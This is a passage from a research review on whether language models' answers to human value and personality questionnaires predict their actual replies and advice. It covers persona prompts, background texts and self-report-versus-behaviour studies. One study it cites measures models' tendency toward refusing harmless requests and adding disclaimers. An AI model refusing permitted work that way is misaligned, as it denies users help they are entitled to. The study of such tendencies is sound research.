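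Noise in the dataset probably lowers these correlations. Each reply had about 46 ratings, and with that few, a correlation of 0.30 arises by chance about 2% of the time. With 520 replies and ten values, about 110 combinations would pass the 0.30 threshold even if no reply were related to any value, and the dataset has 286. The labels still carry some information, because people whose ratings weren't used to set them also gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles.

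The researchers then gave seven of the models demographic personas and compared the resulting shifts with differences between human groups in the European Social Survey. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two.

| Persona | 40-portrait form | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
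| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

On the questionnaire, the personas moved the scores in directions fairly similar to those seen in people, but the shifts were more than three times as large as the human differences. In the reply probabilities, the average similarity was close to zero. The researchers conclude that questionnaires overestimate how well models can express the values expected of a persona.

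The reply probabilities may be more coherent than they look. If the survey differences are measured from the overall average, men and women differ from it in nearly opposite directions. If every persona, male or female, moved a model's replies in the same direction, that shift's similarity to the human difference would be positive for one sex and negative for the other, by about the same amount. The results for sex, politics and education all show this pattern.

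Each persona's shift was measured against a prompt without a persona, so it includes any effect that the personas share. Comparing the male persona with the female one would remove that shared effect, just as comparing the procession and gravel texts removes the effect of having any text. A human-like difference between the personas might or might not remain.

A study of background text can build this control into its score. Let $\ell_P(r)$ and $\ell_G(r)$ be the log probabilities of reply $r$ after the procession and gravel texts. For a reply that expresses tradition, the shift relative to the other four replies is

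$$D = \left[\ell_P(r) - \ell_G(r)\right] - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r' \neq r}\left[\ell_P(r') - \ell_G(r')\right]$$

If the tradition reply rises from −80.0 to −79.2 and the others rise by 0.3 on average, $D$ is 0.5. This means the odds of the tradition reply against a typical alternative rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6. Longer replies usually have lower probabilities, but much of this length effect cancels because the same reply appears after both texts.

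### Value prompts before other questions

Prompts that name a value have clearer effects outside the questionnaire. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, tradition or another of Schwartz's ten values. They measured charitable choices, helpfulness, everyday behaviour and personality. For each model, they calculated how the values correlated with these measures and how closely the pattern matched that in humans.

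In another condition, the prompt instead contained a 40-portrait questionnaire that a value-prompted model had already filled in. A third condition used both.

| Text before the behaviour questions | Average match | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value prompt | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Filled-in questionnaire | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.41 |

These figures measure how closely the pattern of correlations between a model's values and its behaviour matches the pattern in people, not how strong those correlations are. A model whose correlations were all half as strong as people's would still score a perfect 1. Most of the behaviour measures were also questionnaires, so they share some of the weaknesses of the portraits.

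With GPT-OSS-120B, a questionnaire already filled in with ratings guided later answers as effectively as the value prompt did. If a study puts the portraits and the everyday requests in the same conversation, the replies to the requests may follow the earlier ratings rather than the background in the prompt. The shift in the replies would then match the shift in the ratings even if the background had no direct effect on the replies.

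Naming a value also has a strong effect on choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different value. Models asked to pick the action that best fitted a named value were right 88.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models were told to answer as a person who strongly endorsed that value, accuracy fell by 3.9% on average in the worst-affected model.

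The demographic personas didn't name a value, and the Value Portrait replies were hard to recognise as expressing one. That may be why their effects looked so different. A text about a procession doesn't name a value either, so strong results from value prompts are a poor guide to its effect.

### Scores and behaviour across models

Other studies test whether the models that score highest on a trait also show it most in their behaviour. Even if that link is weak across models, a shift in one model's answers could still come with a shift in its behaviour.

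The links between questionnaire answers and behaviour may be weak because questionnaires written for humans cover the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about the behaviour of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The 25 models answered each item 30 times, and their answers formed five consistent factors. The models also replied to 20 ordinary prompts. 151 people rated some of these replies, and three AI judges each rated all of them except those from models made by the judge's own developer.

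| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Estimates for single factors are much less certain. The interval for verbosity, the only factor with a sizeable correlation, runs from −0.18 to 0.70.

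Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the result for guardedness. The ratings had a reliability of 0.62 and the self-reports 0.94, so correcting for unreliability only moves the correlation from −0.14 to −0.14/√(0.62 × 0.94), or about −0.18. For responsiveness, a study that used only AI judges would have found a fair match with self-report, which the human ratings don't support. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04), but it is a good reason to have people score some replies.

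Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The tests correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, the correlation between sexism and racism scores was 0.47. The researchers then had 16 of the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. Correlations between test scores and behaviour were weakly positive or negative, and those for sexism and racism were negative.

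Model size may also confound the behaviour measures. In the housing task, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users rose from 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 3.21 for the 72B version, and was only 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B. A small model may lack the information about neighbourhoods needed to favour either group. If larger models are also better at recognising and rejecting racist statements, model size alone could produce a negative correlation.

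The measure of sexism in the letters counts stereotypically female words, and its list includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter that praises "her skills" therefore scores higher than one that praises "his skills". Comparing one model across background texts keeps model size constant, and using the same requests removes a fixed bias like this one. But the measure must still detect a change in the value.

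### How well people's stated values predict their choices

People don't always act on the values they report either, so a weak link between reported values and choices may not be unusual in models. Huang and colleagues recruited 55 people born and living in the United States and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Each completed the 40-portrait questionnaire and answered about 110 of the Reddit questions. Ten models did the same two tasks but answered more of the Reddit questions. The correlation between the questionnaire profile and the choice profile was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models.

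This doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Both figures seem to compare average profiles over only ten values, so the 95% intervals are wide, about −0.30 to 0.83 for people and −0.39 to 0.79 for models. Some of the questionnaire prompts also told the models that the test measured Schwartz's values, which made the test especially easy to recognize.

Averages also can't show whether the people who value tradition most are the ones who choose it most. The average choices of people and models correlated at 0.99, so some actions were probably better answers to the posts. Value Portrait provides better evidence about individuals, because its held-out raters' questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with. But someone who says a reply resembles their own thinking may not act on it.

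The human figures are a fair objection to calling models uniquely inconsistent, but they don't make it safer to infer behaviour from ratings. A correlation of 0.41 means that one profile explains about 17% of the variation in the other, which is a weak basis for predicting the advice of either a person or a model. None of these studies measured the more relevant human figure, which is how far a text that shifts people's ratings also shifts their decisions.

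### What to conclude from each pattern

If the procession text raises tradition in both the ratings and the replies, compared with the gravel text, its effect extends beyond the questionnaire. The researcher can report that the model favours tradition more in its ratings and its advice while the text is in the prompt. This doesn't show that the assistant's values changed, because a model answering as a villager would also shift in both.

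If only the ratings shift, the report should describe the result as a change in how the model answers the questionnaire. The model may have recognized the value, but there are other possible reasons. To claim that the replies did not shift, the study needs an equivalence test and evidence that the explicit persona did change the replies. If the explicit persona did not change them either, the requests may have been too insensitive to detect a shift.

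If the model's replies shift but its questionnaire ratings don't, the questionnaire may have missed a real change, perhaps because the ratings were already near the top of the scale or because the model has a standard way of describing itself. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports a similar mismatch. Training to follow instructions changed the reply probabilities in similar ways across model pairs (average cosine 0.78), but those changes did not resemble the changes in the same models' questionnaire scores (−0.10). The background text may also have supplied a fact that was useful for the request, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with requests to which the text's facts don't apply. If the shift remains, the study can report that the text makes the model's advice more favourable to tradition, even though its ratings stayed the same.
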